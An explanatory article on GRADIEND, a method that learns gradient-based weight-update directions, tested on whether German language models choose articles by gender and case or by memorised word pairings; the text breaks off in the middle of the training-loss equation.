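# Learned Parameter-Update Directions as a Way to Locate Grammatical Features in Language Models

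## German articles, gradients and the question of where grammar is stored

A parameter-update direction is a list of small changes, one for each of a chosen set of a language model's adjustable numbers, that together push the model towards one word and away from another. Researchers can learn such a direction from examples, apply it to the model, and see which other predictions change along with the intended one. GRADIEND (short for "gradient encoder decoder") is the method with the most direct evidence on grammar, and its main grammatical test case is the German word for "the".

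German has six singular forms of "the" (including "der", "die" and "das"), and the right one depends on the noun's gender and its role in the sentence. A model that writes "die Gabel" (the fork) may have derived the article from "Gabel" being feminine and the subject of its sentence, or it may have memorized the pairing because the two words appeared together so often in training. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining which of the model's parameters would have to change for it to prefer a different article.

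Correct output alone cannot show whether a model has learned a rule that pronouns match their nouns or has only remembered a large number of pairings. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, gave seven models German sentences such as "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the female vet said that ___ does not work at weekends) and checked which of four pronouns each model rated most probable. With no earlier sentence to copy from, the models were almost perfect on "er" (he) and "sie" (she), which either explanation would predict. On "xier" and "en", two recently coined gender-neutral pronouns, they scored close to zero until an earlier sentence supplied the pronoun. The failure with "xier" does not settle the question either, because a person with good grammar who had never learned the word would also fail. When Mewes and colleagues added a sentence about somebody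 else with a different pronoun, accuracy fell for all four pronoun sets, and most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun. This result is more suggestive because it looks like copying from the surface of the text, but it concerns keeping track of people more than it concerns gender.

### How a model predicts a word

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. Activations are the values the model computes while it processes a text, so they differ from text to text. On a sound engineer's mixing desk, the slider positions would be the parameters and the needles that move with the music would be the activations.

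Models learn to predict words in one of two ways. In masked prediction, the model predicts a blanked-out word from the words on both sides. In left-to-right prediction, it uses only the words so far, like the suggestion bar on a phone. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) draws the same distinction formally. In its definition, a left-to-right model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each symbol given the symbols before it.

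The difference between masked and left-to-right models matters a lot for German articles, because the noun that fixes the gender comes after the article. "Ich sehe ..." (I see ...) can continue with "den Löffel" (the spoon), "die Gabel" (the fork) or "das Messer" (the knife), and the words before the article don't favour any of them. Drechsel and colleagues studied four masked models, GermanBERT (109 million parameters), EuroBERT (212 million), GBERT (336 million) and ModernGBERT (1.06 billion), and two left-to-right models, GermanGPT-2 (124 million) and a Llama model (3.2 billion). The left-to-right models needed a small extra classifier that reads a few positions past the missing article and picks one of the six articles. All six models are fairly small, and Drechsel and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about scale from the findings.

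To make a prediction, a model computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary. This score is the word's logit, and it works like the points a judge awards before anyone converts them into a ranking. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary holds only "der", "die" and "das", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

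- "der": e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665
- "die": e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.245
- "das": e⁰ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.090

The loss is a penalty for a poor prediction, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target word. Here the model gave "der" a probability of about 67 per cent and "die" about 24 per cent, so the loss is 0.41 if the target is "der" and 1.41 if it is "die".

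For each parameter, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving all the parameters a small step against the gradient. The calculation begins at the logits, where the gradient is the probability minus one for the target word and the probability itself for every other word. With "der" as the target, the three entries are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. A step against this gradient raises the logit of "der" and lowers the other two, which *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* describes as an attractive and a repulsive component. The chain rule of calculus carries these values back to every parameter in the network.

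The target does not have to be the correct word. If "die" is the target in a sentence that calls for "der", the gradient describes the parameter changes that would make the wrong article more likely. Computing the gradient does not change the model's parameters.

### Twelve cells and six words

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that the words around them have to match. German has three genders, which for most things have no connection with sex. The spoon is masculine ("der Löffel"), the fork feminine ("die Gabel") and the knife neuter ("das Messer"). Case marks a noun's role in its sentence, much as English "he" becomes "him" when it is an object. The nominative marks the subject ("Der Hund schläft", the dog sleeps) and the accusative the direct object ("Ich sehe den Hund", I see the dog). The dative typically marks a recipient ("Ich gebe dem Hund Wasser", I give the dog water)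 and the genitive an owner ("der Napf des Hundes", the dog's bowl).

Three genders and four cases make twelve combinations, or cells:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Only six words fill the twelve cells. "Der" fills three, "die", "das", "dem" and "des" fill two each, and "den" fills one. Linguists call this sharing of forms syncretism. English has a little of it too. "You" is the same word in "you see the dog" and "the dog sees you", whereas "he" changes to "him". The German plural reuses "die", "den" and "der", and Drechsel and colleagues studied only the singular.

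German often uses the same article for different combinations of gender and case. This overlap, called syncretism, helps test how a model chooses articles. In "Der Hund schläft" (the dog sleeps), "der" is masculine and nominative, while in "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" (I give the cat water), it is feminine and dative. Suppose the model's weights are changed to make "die" more likely and "der" less likely before masculine nominative nouns. If the model chooses articles by gender and case, this should not turn "der Katze" into "die Katze", because "Katze" is neither masculine nor nominative here. If the model instead relies on the word "der" and the words that usually appear near it, "die" may well become more likely there too. This test would be impossible if each of the twelve singular combinations of gender and case had its own article, because changing how the model treats a combination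 would always mean changing how it treats a single word.

The table also allows the reverse comparison, in which the words stay the same and the grammar differs. Changing "der" to "die" can mean going from masculine to feminine in the nominative, or from dative to nominative within the feminine. A researcher can learn an update direction for each change and see how far the two agree. Drechsel and colleagues framed the study as a contest between a memorization hypothesis and a rule-encoding hypothesis, but both require some memory. Nothing about a fork makes it feminine, so even a model that follows rules has to store the gender of "Gabel" (fork) somewhere. The hypotheses differ on how the model then arrives at "die".

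### Where the method comes from

GRADIEND compresses a gradient into a single number and decodes that number into an update direction. Jonathan Drechsel and Steffen Herbold of the University of Passau developed the method for social bias. The paper *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), which was a preprint in 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR the following year, used it to learn and reduce associations with gender, race and religion. The German article study came next, with Erisa Bytyqi as a third author. It appeared in July at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, but *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), which describes software for the method, had already cited it as prior work in February. In September, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared gradient methods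 with activation methods on 15 tasks and ten models. Its grammatical tasks are the number and person of pronouns, so it does not retest the German articles.

All four papers come from the same group in Passau, and no other group appears to have published a replication. The closest is in the software paper, where Drechsel and Herbold reran their bias and article experiments on a multilingual model and again found that directions for the same pair of articles tend to share parameters. This is a useful check that the result holds on another model, but it was done by the same people with the same method. The group has released its code and data, which other researchers could use to test the result.

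### Reading a feature, using it and changing it

People who say that a model "encodes gender" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that someone can read gender off the model's internal state, that the model uses gender when it picks a word, or that changing certain weights alters how the model handles gender.

To read a grammatical feature from a model, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that recovers a property such as case from the model's activations. If the probe correctly identifies the case in sentences it has not seen, the activations contain information about case. As Drechsel and Herbold note in the September comparison, the model may not use that information.

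To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene in its computation, altering the activations that seem to carry the feature and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Drechsel and colleagues cite a 2021 study of English grammar in which Finlayson and colleagues modified a model's internal representations and systematically changed how it matched verbs to their subjects.

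An update direction bears most directly on the claim about change. If adding it to the weights makes "die" more probable where "der" was previously the most likely article, then that change to the weights alters the choice of article. This doesn't show that the model stores its knowledge of articles in the altered weights, because changing them could affect the choice even if that knowledge were stored elsewhere.

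Experimental evidence supports this caution. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location in a model, then applied it to randomly chosen locations. Some of these edits worked as well as retraining the full model for the desired behaviour. They concluded that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the behaviour resides at the edited location. They edited internal representations, whereas GRADIEND edits weights, so their result applies to GRADIEND only by analogy, though the logic seems to me the same in both cases.

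*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already listed three things that a successful edit in such an experiment does not show: that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, that the edited component had to change for the behaviour to change, and that no other component would have been better to edit.

The Passau group's own descriptions do not always distinguish between locating a feature and changing it. In the package documentation, aieng-lab, the group's software account, tells users that they can "find where a language model encodes a feature" and, in the same sentence, that they can rewrite the model to strengthen or weaken it. The abstract of the original GRADIEND paper uses the narrower phrase "which weights of a model need to be changed". But a successful edit doesn't show that those weights needed to be changed, since changing a different set might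 have had the same effect. In the German study, the update changes every selected parameter at least slightly, so to say anything about location, Drechsel and colleagues had to rank the parameters by the size of their entries in the direction and keep the top thousand.

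## How two competing words give a direction in parameter space

In "___ Löffel ist sauber" (the spoon is clean), the missing article is "der", because "Löffel" is masculine and the subject of the sentence. To find out which weights bear on that choice, Drechsel and colleagues set a second article against it, for instance "die". They call "der" the factual target and "die" the alternative target. Each word has its own loss, and from the two losses come three lists of numbers, with one entry per selected parameter:

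- The factual gradient is the gradient of the loss when "der" is the target.
- The alternative gradient is the gradient of the loss when "die" is the target.
- The gradient difference is the factual gradient minus the alternative gradient.

The sentence and the weights are the same in both calculations. Only the word that counts as correct changes.

In the original GRADIEND paper, Drechsel and Herbold did this with pronouns. In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the factual target is "she" and the alternative is "he". They subtracted the gradient for one word from the gradient for the other so that parameter changes common to both would cancel, leaving those that concern gender.

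The gradients for "she" and "he" differ at the blank, before either word has appeared in the text, because the loss depends on the target word. In a left-to-right model, the activations up to the blank are identical for both words, so subtracting one set from the other gives zero. Drechsel and Herbold explain in the September comparison that a researcher who wants a contrast between activations has to write each word into the sentence first.

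### Why all the other words cancel

For two words competing for one blank, a few lines of algebra show exactly what the subtraction removes. Write z(w) for the logit of word w, and Z for the sum of e^z(v) over every word v in the vocabulary. The softmax probability of w is then e^z(w) / Z, which makes the loss:

loss(w) = −z(w) + log Z

The term log Z depends on every logit in the vocabulary, but it is the same number whichever word is the target. Subtracting the two losses therefore removes it:

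loss(der) − loss(die) = z(die) − z(der)

Because differentiation is linear, the gradient difference equals the gradient of the logit gap, which is the alternative word's logit minus the factual word's logit. This equality is exact for any network that ends in a softmax, regardless of how many layers come before it.

The three-word example from the introduction, with logits of 2 for "der", 1 for "die" and 0 for "das", gives a quick check. The losses were 0.41 and 1.41, which differ by −1, and the logit gap is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradients at the logits are:

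| | der | die | das |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual gradient | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Alternative gradient | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Gradient difference | −1 | 1 | 0 |

"Das" cancels out, and in a full vocabulary so would every word except the two competing ones. The bottom row would be −1, 1 and 0 for any logits.

Log Z cancels only when both targets have the same context. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a long word may consist of several. A left-to-right model predicts a word's second token from a context that includes the first, so once two words differ in a token, their later tokens have different contexts and log Z no longer cancels. In the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold avoided this by using only the first token of each target for their gradient methods. The German sentences can contain up to four blanks for the same article. Log Z then cancels at each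 blank separately, and the result combines several logit gaps. For the left-to-right models in the German study, the logits are the six outputs of the added article classifier, so the gradients describe the original model and the classifier together.

Other researchers had already used contrasts between two words to explain predictions. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) covers methods for explaining why a model predicts one word instead of another given word, including gradient methods that score the input words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) measures how much each input token adds to the logit difference between the two words, on grammar tests such as determiner-noun agreement. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) projects the model's last internal vector to keep only the part that separates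 the two candidate answers. These methods attribute the model's preference to the input or to activations, whereas GRADIEND works with the parameters.

The algebra also shows that the subtraction isolates less than was hoped in the original GRADIEND paper. It leaves a preference between two words. Anything in the sentence that raises the probability of "der" relative to "die" contributes to this preference, including the gender of "Löffel", its case, or a memorized pairing of "der" with "Löffel". Subtraction cannot separate these influences, so a researcher who wants a direction for gender alone has to rely on the choice of sentences.

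### Which way the update pushes

The sign is easy to get wrong because training subtracts gradients, while here one adds them. The gradient of a quantity points in the direction in which it rises fastest. The gradient difference is the gradient of z(die) − z(der), so adding a small multiple of it to the weights raises "die" relative to "der", and subtracting the same multiple favours "der". Equivalently, adding it raises the loss for "der" relative to the loss for "die".

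Reversing the order of subtraction reverses the direction. Drechsel and Herbold used this in the bias study, where one order strengthens the model's association between a name and a pronoun and the other weakens it.

The algebra guarantees that a small enough step changes the gap between the two words, but not that "die" becomes more probable. The same update might also raise "das", so "die" could gain on "der" while both lose probability to "das". An experimenter has to measure whether the probability of "die" rises.

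### A model with four weights

A toy model makes the calculation small enough to do by hand. It knows only "der" and "die". A pair of numbers, x, stands for everything the network has computed about the sentence, and a table of four weights, W, turns x into another pair of numbers, Wx. Each word has an output vector u, and its logit is

z(w) = u(w) · (Wx)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Let the starting values be:

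- W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves any vector unchanged.
- u(der) = (1, 0) and u(die) = (0, 1).
- x = (2, 0) for a masculine nominative context such as the spoon sentence.

Then Wx is (2, 0), the logit of "der" is 2 and the logit of "die" is 0. The logit gap is −2, and the softmax gives "der" a probability of 0.88.

Only W can change in this model, and the output vectors stay fixed. In the original paper, Drechsel and Herbold similarly left the prediction layers out of the selected parameters, so that an update would change the language model itself and not just the part that converts its result into words.

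The gap depends on W as follows. The difference between the output vectors, u(die) − u(der), is (−1, 1), so the gap is the second entry of Wx minus the first. With x = (2, 0), the first entry is twice the top-left weight and the second is twice the bottom-left weight:

gap = 2 × (bottom-left weight) − 2 × (top-left weight)

Raising the bottom-left weight by a small amount therefore raises the gap by twice that amount, raising the top-left weight lowers it by twice that amount, and the two weights on the right have no effect. These four rates of change are the gradient difference. They also form a multiplication table, with the entries of u(die) − u(der) down the side and the entries of x along the top:

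| | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **−1** | −2 | 0 |
| **1** | 2 | 0 |

Mathematicians call such a table the outer product of the two vectors. One vector comes from the words and the other from the context.

Adding 0.1 times this table to W changes its rows to (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 1), and Wx becomes (1.6, 0.4). The logit gap moves from −2 to −1.2. The probability of "der" falls from 0.88 to 0.77, so it is still the more likely word.

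The size of the move, 0.8, is the step size (0.1) times the squared length of (−1, 1), which is 2, times the squared length of x, which is 4, so the same step has a larger effect in a context with a longer vector. Its effect in another context depends on how closely that context's vector points in the same direction as x.

### Small steps and confident predictions

A gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to the current weights, and it can be inaccurate for larger ones. At the start, the slope of the toy model's probability curve predicts that a step of 0.1 will lower the probability of "der" to 0.80, but the actual value is 0.77. For a step of 2, the same slope predicts a probability of about −0.8, which is impossible.

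The logit gap itself changed exactly as predicted, but only because the toy model has a single layer of weights. In a deeper network, the weights of one layer multiply the results of another. Suppose an output is the product of two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. The output has a slope of 1 with respect to each weight, so raising both by 0.1 should increase it by 0.2, but the actual increase is 0.21. Raising both by 1 should add 2 but adds 3. A direction learned from gradients is therefore reliable for small changes but needs testing for larger ones. A large entry in the direction means that the preference is sensitive to that weight, but the weight may not store grammatical knowledge.

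Gradients of the loss can also be very small at important weights. When the model gives the right article a probability close to 1, there is almost no loss left to reduce, and every entry of the factual gradient at the logits is close to 0. The chain rule multiplies by these entries, so the factual gradient is usually close to 0 for the weights as well.

In the toy model, replacing the context (2, 0) with (6, 0) makes the prediction more confident. The table gives the size of the largest entry in each gradient, ignoring its sign:

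| Context | Probability of "der" | Factual gradient | Alternative gradient | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.238 | 1.762 | 2 |
| (6, 0) | 0.998 | 0.015 | 5.985 | 6 |

The factual gradient falls almost to zero in the more confident context, even though the logit gap is three times as sensitive to the weights. The alternative gradient grows, because a model that assigns "der" a high probability incurs a large loss when the target is "die". The two gradients have opposite signs here, so subtracting one from the other adds their sizes.

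The original GRADIEND takes the factual gradient as its input and learns to produce the gradient difference from it. When Drechsel and colleagues applied this method to German articles, the language models were often so confident about the article that the factual gradients were close to zero, and training became unstable. They therefore used the alternative gradient as the input. When the factual gradient is almost zero, the gradient difference is almost exactly the alternative gradient with its sign reversed. In sentences where the language model is confident, GRADIEND thus receives nearly the same information that it has to reproduce, and the difficulty lies in compressing that information into a single number.

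### Context and word in a real network

The outer product in the toy model is a special case of a general rule. Each weight matrix in a network receives an input vector for every token in the text. During backpropagation, it also receives a backward signal for every token, a vector that describes how the loss would change if the matrix's output at that token changed. The gradient for the matrix is the sum, over all tokens, of the outer product of these two vectors. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Backward Lens* to work out what the gradients of real language models contain.

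This limits how complex the gradient can be. In a single outer product, every row is a multiple of the same row, which means the matrix has rank 1. A sum of outer products over n tokens has rank at most n. Katz and colleagues checked this with 100 prompts in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where many researchers think models mainly store facts. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of tokens in more than 98.5 per cent of cases. In the last layer it was 1, because only the final token's vector affects the prediction there.

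In one example, Katz and colleagues took the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which GPT-2 Medium completes with "Barcelona", and computed the gradient for the target "Paris". The prompt has six tokens, so six pairs of vectors account for the whole gradient of a matrix with 4,096 neurons. They read these vectors with the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the network's final result and lists the words it would make most likely. Halfway up the network, the lens gave "football" and "golf" for the input vector at "plays", and "Team" for the one at "for". The backward signal at "for" pointed away from "Paris", so subtracting it, as training does, pushes the model towards "Paris". The gradient thus combined information about the context, from the inputs, with information about the new word, from the backward signal.

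A second example is closer to a contrast between two articles. Katz and colleagues used the prompt "Pikachu is a type of" and computed the gradient for the target "music" instead of "Pokémon". In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, the backward signal at the last token had "Pokémon" among its highest-scoring words and "music" among its lowest-scoring. An ordinary training step subtracts the gradient, so it would remove some of "Pokémon" and add some of "music". "Pokémon" appears in the signal because the model had given it a high probability, even though nobody specified it as a rival.

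The gradient difference at the logits is −1 for the factual word, 1 for the alternative word and 0 for every other word, so the backward signal starts as the alternative word's output vector minus the factual word's. The sentence is the same for both words, so the inputs to each weight matrix are also the same. The gradient difference for each matrix is therefore a sum of outer products between these shared inputs and the difference of the two backward signals.

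These findings do not all apply equally well to the German study. The sum of outer products follows from the chain rule, so it applies to any matrix that multiplies vectors in this way, including in masked models. The recognizable words in the vectors were observed in left-to-right models, and Katz and colleagues found the vectors harder to interpret in the lower layers. The low rank also matters less once gradients are averaged, because the limit on the rank grows with the total number of tokens in the batch. Drechsel and colleagues used batches of 32 sentences for most models.

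Katz and colleagues also built an update without a backward pass. They took the outer product of the last token's input to one feed-forward matrix and the output vector of the desired word, then added a multiple of it to that matrix. In a test on 1,000 facts, this changed the model's answer to the edited prompt about as well as established editing methods. It did worse than one of them, ROME, at carrying the change over to paraphrases and at leaving other prompts unaffected. Such an update can make the model produce the desired word without capturing the fact behind it. Similarly, an update that successfully changes the model's choice of article may not capture the grammar behind that choice.

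The German article "der" stands for different genders and cases in "Der Hund schläft" and "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser". If "die" is the alternative in both sentences, both gradient differences start from the same backward signal, the output vector of "die" minus that of "der". Differences in grammar can enter only through the context, which supplies the inputs in the outer product and also affects how the signal changes as it passes back through the layers. Two directions for the same pair of articles may therefore resemble each other partly because they involve the same two words, even in a model that represents gender and case separately.

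## How the training examples for gender and case are built

Comparing a change of gender with a change of case requires sentences sorted by cell. Searching for an article such as "der" cannot sort them, because syncretism means the same article appears in several cells. Drechsel and colleagues therefore ran text from German Wikipedia through spaCy, an open-source program that labels each word with its part of speech and, where they apply, its gender, case and number. They took short blocks of articles at wide intervals from a March 2022 copy, so they covered varied topics without having to process the whole encyclopedia.

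### From a sentence to a dataset

Their own illustration is "Der Algorithmus analysiert die Struktur der Daten" (the algorithm analyses the structure of the data), which contains three articles. The first, "Der", is masculine nominative and "die" is feminine accusative. The last one, "der" before "Daten", is plural, so it drops out. The sentence therefore gives two training examples:

- "___ Algorithmus analysiert die Struktur der Daten" goes into the masculine nominative dataset.
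- "Der Algorithmus analysiert ___ Struktur der Daten" goes into the feminine accusative dataset.

Everything except the masked article stays visible to the model. To enter the dataset for a cell, a sentence has to pass these filters:

- It contains the cell's article, and spaCy has given every occurrence of that article the cell's gender and case, in the singular.
- The article occurs no more than four times.
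- The sentence is 50 to 500 characters long.
- It contains no more than three named entities, such as people or places.
- It does not duplicate a sentence already in the dataset.

If applied literally, the first filter would exclude the algorithm sentence from the masculine nominative dataset, because "der Daten" contains a second "der", which is plural. Either the filter treats "Der" and "der" as different words or the illustration is simplified. The filter also removes sentences like "Ich weiß, dass der Hund der Nachbarin im Garten schläft" (I know that the neighbour's dog is asleep in the garden), where "der" is first masculine nominative and then feminine genitive. Such sentences would be useful because they test quite directly whether a model distinguishes the two uses.

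The twelve datasets have these sizes:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 34,350 | 30,538 | 23,437 | 34,087 |
| Neuter | 33,350 | 19,012 | 16,075 | 25,351 |
| Feminine | 61,328 | 34,801 | 46,601 | 38,811 |

Drechsel and colleagues give 19,000 as the size of the smallest dataset in their main text, but their size table lists 16,075 for the neuter dative. They used about 80 per cent of each dataset for training and split the rest between validation and testing. During training, they repeated examples from the smaller datasets so that all twelve combinations of gender and case appeared equally often, because the largest dataset is nearly four times the size of the smallest.

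Another 9,570 sentences serve as a neutral reference. Drechsel and colleagues took them from a collection of German news text after removing every sentence with a determiner or a third-person pronoun, along with very short sentences and those dominated by names. They describe the result as largely free of gender and case cues. Adjective endings may be an exception, because the filters they list do not cover them. For example, "kaltes Wasser" (cold water) is recognizably neuter without an article. The neutral sentences also differ from the others in genre, so the differences between the two sets are not purely grammatical.

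### Nineteen transitions

The factual target is always the article that stood in the original sentence, while the alternative target depends on the transition. For the transition between masculine and feminine nominative, the algorithm sentence has "der" as its factual target and "die" as its alternative, and feminine nominative sentences have the reverse. For the transition between masculine nominative and masculine dative, the algorithm sentence has "dem" as its alternative.

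Drechsel and colleagues allowed a transition to change the gender or the case, but never both. The article table contains 30 such changes, 12 of gender and 18 of case. Five of them leave the article as it was (feminine nominative and accusative are both "die") and so offer no contrast. Another six are the only transition between their two articles. Drechsel and colleagues left these out because they wanted to compare several transitions between the same two words. That leaves 19, seven of gender and twelve of case:

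| Articles | Changes of gender | Changes of case |
|---|---|---|
| der, die | masculine–feminine in the nominative | feminine: nominative–dative, nominative–genitive, accusative–dative, accusative–genitive |
| der, dem | feminine–masculine and feminine–neuter in the dative | masculine: nominative–dative |
| der, des | feminine–masculine and feminine–neuter in the genitive | masculine: nominative–genitive |
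| das, die | feminine–neuter in the nominative and in the accusative | none |
| das, dem | none | neuter: nominative–dative, accusative–dative |
| das, des | none | neuter: nominative–genitive, accusative–genitive |
| dem, des | none | masculine: genitive–dative; neuter: genitive–dative |

"Den" is missing because it fills only one cell, so every transition that involves it is the only one for its pair of articles.

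Only the first three rows use the same two words for a change of gender and a change of case. For example, "der" and "die" mark a difference in gender between "Der Löffel ist sauber" (the spoon is clean) and "Die Gabel ist sauber" (the fork is clean), but a difference in case between "Die Katze schläft" (the cat sleeps) and "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" (I give the cat water).

However, these two transitions share the feminine nominative as well as their words. In both, a feminine nominative sentence has "die" as its factual target and "der" as its alternative, so half of the examples with a real contrast come from the same dataset, with the same targets and gradients. The two learned directions would therefore resemble each other to some extent whatever the model had learned about German. A cleaner comparison is between the masculine–feminine change in the nominative and the accusative–dative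 change in the feminine, which involve the same two words but share no combination of gender and case.

### Examples that should change nothing

Each transition uses two of the twelve cells. Sentences from the other ten enter the training data as identity pairs, in which the correct article is both the factual and the alternative target. When GRADIEND learns the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative, the feminine dative sentence "Ich gebe ___ Katze Wasser" has "der" for both targets, so its gradient difference is zero and GRADIEND should learn to produce no update for it. Drechsel and colleagues call this a do-not-change constraint and intend it to keep each update specific to its transition. Because all the cells appear equally often, five in six training examples are identity pairs.

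The constraint is narrower than its name suggests. While learning that transition, GRADIEND never receives a feminine dative sentence with "die" as the alternative, so it has no example of how to handle a swap from "der" to "die" in that context. Identity pairs also constrain only GRADIEND's output for a given gradient, whereas an update added to the weights affects every sentence the model processes.

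### How reliable the labels are

All of this depends on spaCy assigning the right cell. Drechsel and colleagues labelled 20 random texts from each dataset by hand and found that spaCy was right in about 83 per cent of them (their limitations section gives 82 per cent). A text with several blanks counted as correct only if spaCy was right about every blank. Accuracy ranged from 100 per cent for the masculine accusative, where "den" is rarely ambiguous, to 70 per cent for the feminine accusative and the masculine and neuter genitive. With only 20 texts per cell, these figures are rough. A score of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48 to 85 per cent.

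Their counts for individual blanks separate two kinds of error. In the first, spaCy chose the wrong cell for a singular article. In the second, the word was something else, such as a plural article or a relative pronoun.

| Article | Blanks checked | Correct | Wrong cell | Not a singular article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| der | 73 | 63 | 4 | 6 |
| die | 50 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| das | 41 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| dem | 42 | 37 | 4 | 1 |
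| des | 43 | 29 | 10 | 4 |

The worst confusion is between masculine and neuter "des". Seven of the 23 blanks that spaCy labelled masculine genitive were neuter, and three of the 20 that it labelled neuter were masculine. The two genders share the article and usually the noun ending ("des Hundes", of the dog, and "des Messers", of the knife), so spaCy needs information about the noun's gender to label them correctly.

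Drechsel and colleagues argue that this noise is unlikely to drive their results, partly because many of the errors involve words outside the article table and add only random noise. Their counts give this limited support, since 26 of the 44 errors are articles assigned to the wrong cell of the table. Errors involving relative pronouns are also not entirely random. In "der Hund, der schläft" (the dog that is sleeping), the second "der" is masculine nominative, like the first.

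The paper's better argument is its comparison of clean and noisy data. In the three "der" datasets and the feminine nominative, only four of the 98 blanks are mislabelled, and transitions between these datasets lead to the same conclusions as those involving the noisier datasets. The error rate also limits how much mislabelling could explain. In the feminine dative dataset, one of the 23 blanks was really masculine nominative. If an update affected only masculine nominative sentences, mislabelling at that rate would make the effect appear in the feminine dative at about 4 per cent of its full strength. A much larger effect there would need another explanation.

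For "des" I find the argument less convincing. When neuter sentences end up in the masculine dataset and masculine sentences in the neuter one, the transitions meant to separate the two genders train partly on each other's examples, which makes their directions more alike. The memorization hypothesis also predicts that directions for the same two words will be alike, so the noise biases the test toward that hypothesis. Drechsel and colleagues add that GRADIEND had earlier found directions for race and religion in noisy data. This shows it can learn from imperfect labels, but comparing two directions also requires that the errors do not make them more alike.

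### When the noun comes after the article

A left-to-right model processes the article before the noun, so Drechsel and colleagues added a mask symbol to the vocabulary of GermanGPT-2 and Llama and had each model process the text after it. They averaged the model's final internal vectors at the next few positions and trained the extra classifier to predict one of the six articles from that average.

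Averaging over too few positions can miss the noun, as in "der kleine silberne Löffel" (the little silver spoon), where two adjectives come first, but averaging over too many reduces the noun's weight in the average. Drechsel and colleagues settled on three positions for GermanGPT-2 and five for Llama. They froze the model's own weights while training the classifier, because otherwise GRADIEND might have found the changes made for the classifier instead of what the model had already learned.

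The classifier is not very good. Drechsel and colleagues measured it by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each article, F1 combines the share of its occurrences that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that article that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over the six articles. Across the numbers of positions they tried, macro F1 ranged from roughly 0.30 to 0.45, while random guessing among six equally common articles would score about 0.17. They concede that these scores are "not too great" for six classes but consider them sufficient for training GRADIEND.

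With this workaround, the gradients come from recovering a missing article in text the model has already processed, and they pass through a classifier that often predicts the wrong article. GermanGPT-2 does not use this classifier to choose articles when it generates German. For the neutral sentences, which have no article to predict, Drechsel and colleagues used gradients from ordinary next-word prediction. In the left-to-right models, neutral and article examples therefore differ in the prediction task as well as in the grammar. Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits comparison with the masked models, but they take the general agreement between the two groups as a sign that the classifier has little influence.

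English pronouns need much less preparation. In the software paper, Drechsel and Herbold contrasted "he", "she" and "it" with "they" by giving the program two lists of words and asking for at least ten words of text before the pronoun. Word matching is enough because none of these pronouns is both singular and plural. "It" can be a subject or an object, but that doesn't affect a study of number.

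The word order is also more convenient for left-to-right models. For the original GRADIEND paper, Drechsel and Herbold collected sentences in which a first name comes before "he" or "she", so the name remains in the input when the text is cut off at the blank. They also filtered more strictly, keeping only the 27,031 of 83,772 sentences in which a BERT model ranked the correct pronoun first for every one of 100 test names.

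In the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold again used only the text before the blank for their pronoun tasks and needed no extra classifier. That text does not always determine the pronoun. In one of their examples, "But certainly ___ had no corporeal existence", the missing word is "I", but "we" or "they" would also be grammatical. Still, earlier sentences often show who is speaking or whom the text is about.

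## How one update direction is learned from many gradients

Every batch of sentences produces its own gradient difference. Replacing "der" with "die" is the same grammatical change in "Der Löffel ist sauber" (the spoon is clean) and "Der Hund schläft" (the dog sleeps), but the gradients also depend on the other words in each sentence. GRADIEND therefore uses its encoder and decoder to combine many such differences into a single direction for the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative.

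### The encoder and the decoder

Let n be the number of selected parameters and g the gradient that goes into the encoder, so that g is a list of n numbers. The encoder computes the encoded value:

h = tanh(w · g + b)

Here w is a list of n learned numbers and b is one more learned number. The function tanh maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. It maps 0 to 0, 1 to about 0.76 and 3 to about 0.995.

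The decoder multiplies h by a learned vector v and adds a learned bias vector c, each with n entries:

output = h v + c

Because h is a single number, all possible outputs lie on one line in parameter space. GRADIEND therefore produces one update direction for a transition rather than a separate update for every sentence.

Training compares the output with the gradient difference D and penalizes the squared error, summed over all n weights:

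loss = ‖h v + c − D‖²

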